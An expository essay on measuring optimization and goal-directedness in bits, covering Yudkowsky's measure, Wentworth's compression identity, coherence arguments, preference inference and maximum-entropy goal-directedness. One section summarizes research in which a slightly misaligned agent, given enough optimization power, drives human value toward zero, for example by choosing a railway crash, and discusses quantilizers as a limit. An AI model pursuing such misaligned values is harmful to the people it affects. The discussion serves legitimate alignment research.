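Information has a standard unit, the bit, so we can compare how much of it a telegram and a photograph contain. A similar unit for optimization would let us measure how much a builder, a search algorithm or natural selection had achieved, whatever its goal. Wentworth's identity seems to supply one, since it converts every gain in expected utility into a reduction in expected code length, measured in bits. An older proposal also measures optimization in bits, but the two measures generally give different results.

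### Improbably good outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how small a target an optimizer hits. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take the negative logarithm. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes is in the top quarter, so reaching it counts as 2 bits. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, one weights them by a default distribution $P_{\text{def}}$, which is the outcome distribution that would hold if no optimization took place:

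$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y:\,u(y)\ge u(x)}P_{\text{def}}(y).$$

An outcome scores 10 bits if the default chance of doing at least that well was 1 in 1,024. The formula uses utility only to rank the outcomes, so changing the unit of utility doesn't change the score.

At the building site, 4 of the 1,024 distinguishable states contain a finished house. If all states are equally likely by default, a house scores 8 bits. In the code that described the site earlier, replacing lumber with a house also saved about 8 bits. The two numbers match by coincidence, because the target model in that example gave a house a probability of one half. A target model that gives a house a probability of 99 percent expresses the same preference with a larger α, but in its code replacing lumber with a house saves 14.6 bits.

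### The unit is still utility

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made this objection in general form in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). A switch to a better choice saves α bits for every util gained, so the number of bits depends on α. In the running example, moving from the lottery that gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to $c$ for certain saves 0.57 bits at $\alpha=1$ and 1.14 bits at $\alpha=2$, though the preferences and the change in the world are the same in both cases. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare the translation into code lengths to adding a constant to one's utility function and carrying on as before. They accept that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, but for that reason they don't think it gives a useful measure of optimization.

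In a reply to localdeity, Wentworth wrote that changes in utility are large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function, while compression makes their size meaningful. But he knew that every utility function has a target model for each α, so compression can make their size meaningful only if something outside the preferences fixes α. In bounded rationality, α describes a limited resource that an experimenter could in principle measure, but an ideal maximizer has no such limit. Without a fixed α, only the ratio of two savings in the same code is meaningful, and it equals the ratio of two utility differences.

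### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It takes the default distribution, the distribution that the agent achieves and the utility function, and returns a score such that:

- small changes in any of the three change the score only slightly;
- multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score alone;
- so does adding a constant to them;
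- the score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default;
- higher expected utility always means a higher score;
- the score of a lottery between two distributions is the corresponding average of their scores.

The last requirement, linearity, is the basis of the analogy with information theory, because a linear measure averages scores for single outcomes just as entropy averages code lengths. There was also an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be interesting and not weird, where "interesting" meant offering some insight that expected utility doesn't.

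Their Proposition 1 shows that the first six requirements nearly rule out the seventh. By linearity, the score is an average $\sum_x P_\theta(x)v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is the score for making $x$ certain. Since the score rises with expected utility, averaging $v$ ranks all lotteries as averaging $u$ does. Two functions that do this differ only in unit and zero point, so $v(x)=k\,u(x)+m$ for some positive $k$. The default has to score zero, which fixes $m$ and leaves

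$$\mathrm{OP}=k\,\bigl(\mathrm{EU}(\theta)-\mathrm{EU}_{\text{def}}\bigr).$$

The number $k$ can depend on the default and the utility function, as long as doubling all utilities halves it. (One also has to exclude an agent that finds all outcomes equally good. If all utilities shrink towards zero in proportion, the score stays the same, but at zero it would have to jump to zero, which breaks continuity.)

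One can set $k$ by dividing by the utility difference between two chosen outcomes, but this only rescales expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concede that a subtler choice of $k$ might be more interesting. A commenter on their first post had suggested choosing $k$ to measure improvement in standard deviations of utility under the default. With a uniform default, making $c$ certain is an improvement of 1.22 standard deviations, whatever the unit of utility. This seems a sensible way to report how unusual a gain is, but it isn't derived from coding theory and isn't measured in bits.

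Subtracting the default isn't enough on its own. Alex Altair once proposed a measure based on the rate at which expected utility changes, which here becomes the gain divided by the default expected utility. A rise from 1 to 2 is then a gain of 100 percent, but adding 99 to all utilities makes it a rise from 100 to 101, a gain of 1 percent.

### Where Yudkowsky's measure fails

Yudkowsky scored single outcomes. To score an action with uncertain results, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average the scores of its possible outcomes. The average is linear by construction, but it can contradict expected utility. Take three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 and a uniform default:

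| Option | Expected utility | Average score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Worst or best, even chances | 2 | 0.79 |
| Leave the default alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |

The gamble scores higher than the middle outcome despite having lower expected utility. Another problem is that an agent that does nothing gets 0.72 bits, as the last row shows. With very many finely ranked outcomes, this score approaches 1.44 bits.

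In the comments on the 2023 post, Altair takes the view that optimization has nothing to do with lotteries. For him, optimization moves a state up an ordering, and only agents need utilities, because only they choose between uncertain results. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), which came out of an AI Safety Camp project, objects that almost every realistic environment is uncertain. It compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability to one that reaches the second-best state 99 percent of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. An ordering alone doesn't determine which agent did better. If these are the only four states and they are equally likely by default, the average scores are 1.21 and 0.99 bits, so the first agent scores higher. But averaging the scores amounts to using them as utilities, and these utilities come from the default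 distribution, not from anyone's preferences. The 2024 post concludes that measures of this kind turn optimization back into maximizing a reward, which makes the ordinal idea less useful than it looked.

Yudkowsky himself had sketched a version for agents with a utility function. It scores a plan by the share of all possible plans with at least as high an expected utility, so it never ranks a worse gamble above a better one. But someone has to specify the set of possible plans. If every lottery over $a$, $b$ and $c$ counts equally as a plan, the lottery with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 scores 2.6 bits, and getting $c$ for certain scores infinitely many bits because it is a single point in a continuum of lotteries.

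MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried another repair, based on the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility counted from the worst outcome. In the running example, $c$ scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises this to 1.58 bits by their formula, close to Yudkowsky's score, although they say such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. They gave up the idea because an outcome that never happens can change the score, which is true whether the score rises or falls.

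### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping linearity. He starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, without regard to anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. An agent that knocks over the furniture on its way to the goal gets no credit for the furniture. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance,

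$$\mathrm{OP}_G(\theta)=\min_{P:\,\mathrm{EU}(P)\ge \mathrm{EU}(\theta)}D(P_{\text{def}}\,\|\,P).$$

When expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to return it to the default level. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that the combined measure meets their other five requirements. But one can't compute a lottery's score from scores for its individual outcomes, so the measure resembles entropy without code lengths.

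It also behaves oddly when an outcome becomes certain. With a uniform default, an expected utility of 1.43 scores 0.22 bits and an expected utility of 1.99 scores 3.85. Making $c$ certain scores infinitely many bits. The only distribution with an expected utility that high gives probability zero to outcomes that were possible by default, so the divergence is infinite. This happens whatever the default probability of $c$, as long as it is below 1. If a lamp already lights 99 times in 100, a repair that makes it light every time counts as infinite optimization. Making the worst outcome certain scores only −1 bit.

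Reversing the arguments of the divergence removes the infinity. The best outcome then scores $-\log_2 P_{\text{def}}(c)$, or 1.58 bits, as in Yudkowsky's measure. The policy that reaches a given expected utility with the least divergence from the default weights the default by $2^{\alpha u(x)}$. This is also the best policy of a bounded agent whose prior is the default, so an expected utility of 1.43 scores 0.21 bits, the same as that agent's divergence from its prior at $\alpha=1$. The expected utility achieved determines $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ isn't a choice of units here. But the reversed measure is not continuous. If the utility of $b$ rises until it equals that of $c$, the score for making $c$ certain drops abruptly from 1.58 to 0.58 bits. That seems a smaller defect than an infinite score for repairing a lamp, since reaching either of two equally good outcomes is easier than reaching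 a single one.

### Large targets and heavy rocks

localdeity backed up the objection to Wentworth's claim with an example. Suppose a complete state of the world takes 100 bits, and someone dislikes a random quarter of the $2^{100}$ states and likes all the others equally. A code for the liked states alone needs 99.58 bits. Satisfying this person shortens the description by only 0.42 bits, however much he or she cares about the result.

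Wentworth considered this a strength of the theory. Someone who accepts three quarters of all states has a large target, which is easy to hit. Other agents will probably also have to give up very little to satisfy that person, which matters if they want to make a deal.

The reply suits Yudkowsky's measure better than Wentworth's formula. The figure of 0.42 bits comes from comparing two codes, one for all states and one for the liked states, whereas Wentworth's formula compares two distributions over outcomes under a single code. Suppose liked states have utility 1 and disliked states have utility 0. Starting from equal probabilities, expected utility rises from 3/4 to 1, so the saving is $\alpha/4$ bits. If the person liked just one state out of $2^{100}$, the saving would be almost exactly $\alpha$ bits. So for the same $\alpha$, the saving in expected code length is about four times as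 large for the harder goal, while Yudkowsky's measure rises from 0.42 bits to 100.

localdeity also denied that small targets are hard to hit. Typing 100 digits of one's own choosing picks one possibility out of $10^{100}$, or about 332 bits. Raising one's net worth to a trillion dollars, on a scale from zero to a trillion, picks one out of $10^{12}$, or about 40 bits, and is far more difficult. In another example, a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and three people want ten heavy rocks in the bottom row, in the left column and in the top row. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical rocks, so each wish amounts to 44 bits. If the rocks start level with the bottom row, however, the second wish requires lifting rocks by a total of 45 rows and the third by 90.

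Wentworth answered that people care about energy because it is limited and has other uses. Energy used to lift rocks can't be used to improve another part of the world. A description of only the wall leaves out this loss, while one that included the rest of the world would count a greater loss for the top row than for the bottom one.

In a last reply, localdeity took the thermodynamics literally. A charged battery has few possible states, and the waste heat it eventually becomes has very many. A robot that uses the battery's energy to turn one huge stone die to a chosen face may therefore leave the world with more possible states than before. The same energy could turn a thousand small dice, which would fix about 2,585 bits instead of 2.6.

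Wentworth's answer explains why the top row seems harder, but it requires giving up the original claim. Once the description covers everything else that the energy could have done, the saving in bits is α times the net gain in utility over the whole world. The identity guarantees that this saving ranks the options correctly, but the saving doesn't measure how much work went into the wall. A person who gives up a lot elsewhere to fill the top row counts as having optimized less. The dice are a problem only for someone who counts all physical states alike, since a target model need not favor any state of the waste heat over another.

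Yudkowsky left effort out of his measure from the start. In the comments on his 2008 post, he wrote that a problem that is easy for one mind can defeat another, and that chess might seem pointless to a far superior mind because a simple program solves it. On this view, bits describe the result but not the effort, which depends on who is searching. The distinction seems right, so neither measure should be used to judge how difficult something was.

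### Where the default comes from

Wentworth's remark about large targets assumes that all states start out about equally likely. Nearly every possible path of a comet misses the Earth, so anyone trying to prevent a collision has a large target. But if the comet is already on a collision course, it is unlikely to miss by default. The number of bits a deflection counts for therefore depends on the default distribution, and the source of that distribution is the most disputed part of these measures.

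In the comments on the 2023 post, a co-author gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. He puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. Garrett Baker objected to basing the measure on probabilities. Someone who knows exactly how the robot works isn't surprised by a tidy room, so more knowledge would seem to make the robot less of an optimizer. The reply was that the default concerns the room without the robot. Knowing the robot better doesn't change the default, and becoming surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score. To avoid relying on a hypothetical room, one can run an experiment with two identical rooms and put the robot in only one.

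This answers Baker's version of the objection, but the figure of 11 bits still depends on the observer's probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of a tidy room at one in a million gets about 20 bits from the same robot in the same room, and someone who puts it at zero gets infinitely many. Comparing two identical rooms can show whether the robot made a difference, but measuring that difference in bits would require a frequency over many varied rooms. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* argues more generally that if optimizing means bringing about subjectively unlikely states, the concept is as subjective as the probabilities. Another commenter thought that finding the correct default distribution was essentially the whole problem, because that distribution must already reflect that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert.

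Observers can also disagree about what to remove. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan vanished or began to play badly, Shin would take over and be even more likely to win. Compared with a world without him, Filan has lowered his side's chances, although he was trying to raise them. A commenter replied that if Filan only wants his side to win, he fails to optimize by not making way for Shin. That describes the result fairly, but Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the commenter admits that allowing for such mistakes requires considering the player's beliefs.

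A default of random legal moves would give Filan a high score, but it would give a beginner one too, since random play almost never beats anyone who knows the game. Yudkowsky noticed that people often include ordinary human competence in the default without saying so. Solutions that are obvious to a human then count for almost nothing, and in 2008 he saw this as one reason why people said that machines had made no progress towards intelligence. Each of these defaults suits a legitimate question, but a score in bits means little unless one knows which default was used. Measures based on behavior, such as the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), instead assess how far a system acts as though it had a goal.

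### Optimization as a setting

Two recent papers treat the amount of optimization as an input to a model instead of measuring it afterwards. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes an initial distribution, a value function and an optimizing power $k$, and returns a new distribution. At $k=0$ the distribution stays the same. As $k$ grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability goes to states with the highest possible value. The paper's main example multiplies each initial probability by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $g$ is the agent's value function, and normalizes. This is the bounded agent's policy again, with $k = \alpha \ln 2$. Another rule that fits the definition moves all the probability to a best state as soon as $k$ exceeds zero. The same value of $k$ can therefore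 mean a small change under one rule and complete maximization under another.

This doesn't affect the results of Cross and colleagues, which concern the limit of unlimited power, where a change of unit makes no difference. They ask when an agent whose values differ slightly from human values would destroy what humans care about. In one example, humans value four settings of a railway junction at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1. If all settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50. Under the exponential rule it falls to 0.49 at $k=1$ and 0.26 at $k=10$, and it approaches zero as $k$ increases further. The figures for $k=1$ and $k=10$ do depend on the scale, which runs from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever humans consider no state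 perfect and don't value all states equally, there is such an agent that misjudges only one state.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a parameter, interpreted as optimization pressure, to control how far an agent's distribution over policies may move from a uniform one. The paper shows that an agent with an imperfect goal can improve on present performance if its capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. A designer applying such a limit must express it in some unit. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as Taylor's 2016 quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of possible actions. If $q$ is 1/1,024, the quantilizer's choices diverge from a random choice among all actions by exactly 10 bits, whatever the unit of utility. The designer still has to decide which actions to include and how likely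 each would be by default.

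## Whether the identity can tell an optimizer from any other system

The measures of optimization in bits assume a known optimizer with a known utility function. Often an observer knows neither, and wants to find out whether a thermostat, a falling stone or a neural network pursues a goal. Wentworth's identity can't settle this on its own, because the observer can choose the target model after seeing the result. Suppose a stone lies in a field and could have lain in any of a million places. The observer can assign its actual place a utility of 1 and every other place a utility of 0. With $\alpha=30$, the actual place then takes about 0.001 bits to encode and any other place about 30 bits, so the stone did almost as well as possible by this measure. The observer can do the same for any system and any result, so the identity excludes no behavior. It can be used to test whether a system optimizes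 only if the observer fixes the target model before seeing the result.

### Every policy maximizes some utility function

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, applied this recipe to a system's whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. Let $U(h,a)=1$ if the policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns 1 at every step, and any other way of acting earns less. (If an action can end the run early, a system might gain by disobeying once and collecting more rewards later. Paying nothing after the first act of disobedience fixes this.)

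The construction has a target model, as any other utility function does. With four actions at each step and $\alpha=10$, an obedient action takes 0.004 bits to encode and a disobedient one takes 10. A hundred obedient steps take 0.42 bits, compared with 200 in a code that treats all actions alike.

This seems to leave von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without content. Shah explains that most of the theorem's conditions concern lotteries, but an observer who knows a deterministic policy sees only which history results. In a deterministic world, the conditions require little more than non-circular preferences, and ranking the actual history above all others meets that requirement.

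Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each maximizes some utility function and none can be exploited, yet none seems to have a goal. He was arguing against the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI system must be goal-directed because it would look like an expected utility maximizer. He accepts that people may build goal-directed systems, but that depends on how people build things and doesn't follow from the theorem.

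*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent can be incoherent even if an observer can rationalize its behavior, because its actual preferences and beliefs matter. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. An observer can attribute this to a love of swapping. But if the person cares only about fruit, the three pennies are a loss by their own standards and a reason to change. Grace's reply seems right, but it relies on facts about the inside of the agent, which the identity does not contain.

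### Three things called description length

Jeffrey Ladish asked Wentworth whether his result had implications for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Ladish suspected that advanced intelligences would converge on a shared model of the world. Wentworth replied that any such convergence would be in the optimizer's own knowledge, which neither of his two distributions represents. So optimizers could share an understanding of the world and still have different target models.

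To look for signs of a goal, one has to distinguish three lengths:

- the length of the world given the target model, $-\log_2 Q_u(x)$;
- the length of the policy, $K(\pi)$, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the system's actions;
- the length of the utility function, $K(u)$, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the utilities.

The identity concerns only the length of the world given the target model. An observer who may choose any target model can make that length small for every system, so differences between systems have to come from the other two:

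| System | World, given a suitable target model | Policy | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a random table of actions | short | long | long |
| Robot that repeats one twitch | short | short | short |
| Go-playing neural network | short | long | short |

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that a mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, would consist mostly of a large list of apparently arbitrary weights. But "it wants to win at the game of go" is a very short description. Attributing a goal is most useful when a short utility function replaces a long account of what the system does.

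### Adding the cost of the goal

A receiver needs the code to decode a codeword, so a two-part description adds the length of the goal to the length of the outcome given that goal. Grünwald did the same with hypotheses and their errors.

Suppose a state of the world is described by 100 binary digits, and the target model assigns probability 1/2 to one state, the goal, and spreads the rest evenly over the others. When the system reaches the goal, encoding the outcome takes 1 bit instead of 100. But naming an arbitrary state as the goal takes about 100 bits, so the total is about 101 bits, which saves nothing. If the goal is "all zeros" and a 10-bit program can name it, the total is 11 bits, a saving of 89. Such savings are rare because, by the Kraft inequality, at most $2^{90}$ states, or one in 1,024, can have names of 90 bits or less.

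The second part also changes localdeity's example, in which satisfying someone who dislikes a random quarter of the $2^{100}$ states of the world saves 0.42 bits. Specifying which states the person dislikes takes about $0.81\cdot 2^{100}$ bits, or roughly $10^{30}$, so no observer could justify such a goal by the bits it saves on one outcome.

Describing a system by its goal can save bits even when the goal is arbitrary, if the system reaches it repeatedly. Suppose a machine returns 100 switches to the same irregular pattern whenever someone scrambles them. Listing the results of 20 rounds takes 2,000 bits, but describing the pattern once and then using 1 bit per round takes 120. This saving reflects the robustness that Flint requires of an optimizing system.

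A mould that presses every lump of clay into the same irregular shape also reduces code length, as does erasing a disk to all zeros, though neither the mould nor the disk has a goal. A two-part description excludes goals that merely restate the result, but not simple mechanisms, which an observer can describe just as briefly without mentioning a goal.

The count also depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. A language could have a one-digit name for any particular state. The choice of language can therefore decide the result when the record of behavior is short.

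### The wrapper argument

Requiring a short utility function seems to rule out Shah's construction, because $U$ has to contain the whole policy. This works for the random table of actions. It fails for any policy with a short program, since that program needs only a small wrapper to become a utility function: run the program, compare its output with the action taken, and pay 1 if they match. If the wrapper takes $c$ bits,

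$$K(u_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c.$$

So the robot that repeats one twitch has a short utility function, which rewards it for twitching.

A similar inequality holds in the other direction. The best policy can be computed from a utility function, a model of the environment and a general planning program. If the model and the planner together take $c'$ bits, then $K(\pi_u)\le K(u)+c'$. For example, a short program can play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. By this measure, the best policy for a simple utility function is also simple, up to a constant, so simplicity can't distinguish pursuing a goal from following a simple rule.

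The Go player still belongs in its row of the table if computing time counts. The exhaustive search would never finish, whereas the network, with its long list of weights, picks a move quickly. The policy is longer than the goal because real systems have to act in time, a constraint that $K$ does not include.

### Goals and planning methods

An agent may also plan badly, and then its policy depends on both its goal and its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for an observer who knows a person's whole policy $\pi$ and wants to learn what the person values. A planner $p$ is any function that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases. The observer wants to find the right pair $(p,R)$ among those with $p(R)=\pi$.

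Without further assumptions, any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Suppose someone always chooses chocolate over fruit. The person may like chocolate and plan well. Here are some other explanations:

- The person likes nothing in particular and has a planner that outputs this behavior whatever the reward.
- The person is rewarded for each action that the policy prescribes and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
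- The person is penalized for each of those actions and greedily takes the one with the lowest immediate reward.

The explanation with a reward for each prescribed action is the same wrapper as before. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple pairs does not eliminate these three, because they are among the simplest pairs available. Running the planner from the simplest fitting pair on its reward function yields the policy, and a few further instructions turn the policy into any of the three. Each is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a constant. The proof requires a programming language in which these conversions are short, which seems reasonable for ordinary languages.

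They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the length almost unchanged. A person who pursues $R$ competently behaves exactly like one who pursues $-R$ and gets everything backwards. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

Simplicity favors the wrong answer only if the right answer is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. A realistic account of a person has to specify biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that separating goals from mistakes takes information beyond the policy itself. That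 is plausible, but the proved results already make simplicity unreliable, since the degenerate pairs would be among the simplest even if the conjecture were false.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they plan, which observation alone can't supply. Wentworth's identity contains a strong assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner as one that minimizes expected code length. This rules out the indifferent planner and the reversed one, but it leaves no room for mistakes and doesn't rule out the wrapper.

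### What an energy function leaves out

Looking inside a system doesn't automatically solve the problem, because a compact function that its computations minimize need not be its goal. Take a neural network whose layers compute $x_{k+1}=f(W_kx_k)$, where $x_k$ contains the activations of layer $k$ and $W_k$ its weights. Define the energy

$$E(x_1,x_2,\ldots)=\sum_k\bigl\|x_{k+1}-f(W_kx_k)\bigr\|^2.$$

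If the sum starts at $k=0$, the energy for a given input $x_0$ is zero exactly when every layer has the activations that the network computes. With $u=-E$, the network is a perfect optimizer in every run. Given the weights, the formula for $E$ fits on one line and is no harder to state than the network.

The energy function measures whether the network's internal steps follow its own equations, not what the network achieves in the world. Suppose a network steers a robot towards a charging station by choosing the direction with the higher output. Reversing the signs of the weights in its final, linear layer produces a second network that steers the robot away. Both networks bring their energy to zero. Telling which one seeks the station requires knowing how the outputs move the robot and whether those movements bring it closer to the station.

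### Ways to exclude the wrapper

The most direct remedy is to make utility depend on outcomes and not on actions. For example, a robot might circle forever through the same four squares, though it could stop on any of them. If each square has a fixed utility per step, circling yields the average of the four, while stopping on the best square yields that square's utility at every step. Circling is therefore optimal only if all four are equally good and no square within reach is better. Such a utility function permits circling but doesn't predict it, because standing still would be equally good.

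Shah agrees that the theorem becomes more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function has this form, and he notes that such functions can't express everything people care about. The restriction's effect also depends on how the observer describes states. If a state includes a clock, the goal "be on the right square at the right time" explains the circling perfectly. If it includes a log of past actions, the restriction no longer rules out the wrapper.

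Another remedy is to accept a utility function only if it is much shorter than the policy. This rules out the wrapper, which can't be much shorter because recovering the policy from it takes only a few instructions. But without a limit on computing time, no utility function can be shorter than its best policy by more than the length of the planner and the model of the environment. The test is therefore useful mainly when the measure of length counts computing time. Shah similarly expects systems that contain an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function represented explicitly must be fairly simple.

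A short utility function is still weak evidence that a system is an optimizer if an equally short description of the system has no utility function. The observer therefore has to compare descriptions with and without goals, as with the mould and the erased disk.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' rule. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its mechanism (the physical stance) and predicting it from beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). A stone falls along a parabola. Saying that it "wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained, so physics gives the better description. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

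In the formal version, a system receives inputs $x_1,x_2,\ldots$ and produces outputs $y_1,y_2,\ldots$ A device is a direct rule for the probability of each output given the history. An agent is a utility function together with a method of pursuing it. The observer averages the predictions of all devices, weighted by their prior probabilities, to get $M_d(y|x)$, and does the same for agents to get $M_g(y|x)$. If agents and devices are equally likely in advance, then

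$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,x,y)=\frac{M_g(y|x)}{M_d(y|x)+M_g(y|x)}.$$

Since $-\log_2 M(y|x)$ is a code length, the comparison shows which kind of description encodes the system's outputs in fewer bits. Ten bits in favor of agents means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

With probability $1-\varepsilon$, an agent in this model takes one of its best actions, and otherwise it takes one of the rest at random. The observer averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. The resulting probabilities depend only on which actions are best, so changing the unit of utility, which multiplies all utilities by a positive number, has no effect. It also means that a slightly inferior action counts as heavily against an agent as a disastrous one.

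To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible agents had four goals, one for each balloon. The possible devices reacted to their last move and the kind of cell in front of them, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table converts the published code lengths into bits:

| Trajectory | As a device | As an agent |
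|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Following walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Running in circles took 25 steps, which a code without any theory could record in 50 bits, at two bits per move. The agent description needs more than 50 bits, and the device description needs about 25. The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counted as an agent because the balloon was difficult to reach. The 100 random moves take 200 bits without a theory, and both descriptions need more than that. The formula still gives a 92 percent probability that the random mover is a device, because it allows only two possibilities, agent and device.

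Which description is shorter can depend on which agents the model allows. In the basic model, an agent had to keep one goal throughout, so describing the switching trajectory as an agent's took 132.9 bits, compared with 93.0 as a device's. The agent description fell to 43.7 bits only when agents could change goals, with a probability of switching that declines over time.

The experiments also avoid the wrapper by allowing only four goals. Orseau and colleagues describe a universal version that includes every computable device, giving a program of $\ell$ bits prior probability $2^{-\ell}$, and that can treat utility functions the same way. The difficulty returns in this version. A device program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the trajectory. Their utility functions may also depend on actions, so a wrapper can turn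 any deterministic device into an agent. After $T$ steps, this adds a constant plus $\log_2(T+1)$ bits. The logarithmic term comes from having to learn that the agent never errs. Even a very long record of behavior can then shift the odds only a little.

Counting computing time weakens the argument that devices can easily imitate agents, but Orseau and colleagues found that it can favor agents too much. If the time devices spend computing is counted but the time agents spend planning is not, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving a utility function of $\ell$ bits a prior probability of $2^{-2\ell}$. This is reasonable, but the factor of two in the exponent doesn't follow from the theory. They present their definition as relative to the observer's knowledge and biases, and the result does depend on which devices and goals the observer considers.

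### Encoding actions instead of outcomes

MacDermott and colleagues use a different comparison for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This covers competent and incompetent pursuers of the goal without assuming anything else about them. In the decision problems of reinforcement learning, these are the soft-optimal policies $\pi_\alpha$ of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The score of a policy $\pi$ is then

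$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\Bigl[\log_2\pi_\alpha(a_t|s_t)+\log_2 n_t\Bigr],$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$ and $\alpha$ may also be zero, negative or infinite. The score is the number of bits that the hypothesis about the goal saves when one encodes the actions. (The paper uses natural logarithms.)

Its main example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting scale is $\alpha=1$, since $\pi_\alpha$ then also chooses the cheese with probability $2/(2+\tfrac12)=0.8$. Each move takes 0.72 bits on average to encode, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so the score is 0.28. A mouse that always gets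 the cheese scores 1.

Wentworth's identity encodes whether the mouse gets the cheese, while MEG encodes which way it goes. With the same utilities and $\alpha=1$ in the target model, the two give different verdicts:

| Mouse | Expected code length of the outcome | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.32 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Moves at random | 1.32 | 0 |
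| Always avoids the cheese | 2.32 | 1 |
| Moves at random, gets the cheese anyway | 0.32 | 0 |

The last mouse has as good an outcome as the first, and the identity can't distinguish between them. MEG gives the last mouse a score of zero because its moves don't affect the cheese. The stone in the field scores zero for the same reason.

MEG also sets $\alpha$, which the identity leaves open, by fitting it to the observed behavior. At the best $\alpha$, the predicted policy has the same expected utility as the observed one. Doubling all utilities halves this $\alpha$ and leaves the score unchanged. If $\alpha$ were held fixed instead, the perfect mouse would seem more devoted to the doubled utilities, because each of its moves would take 0.03 bits to encode instead of 0.18.

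MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to utility, or multiplying it by any number other than zero, doesn't change the score. The score is zero if the policy chooses at random or if its decisions can't affect utility. It reaches its maximum, the sum of $\log_2 n_t$ over all decisions, if the policy is the only optimal one. A policy can therefore score higher on a longer task, which provides more evidence.

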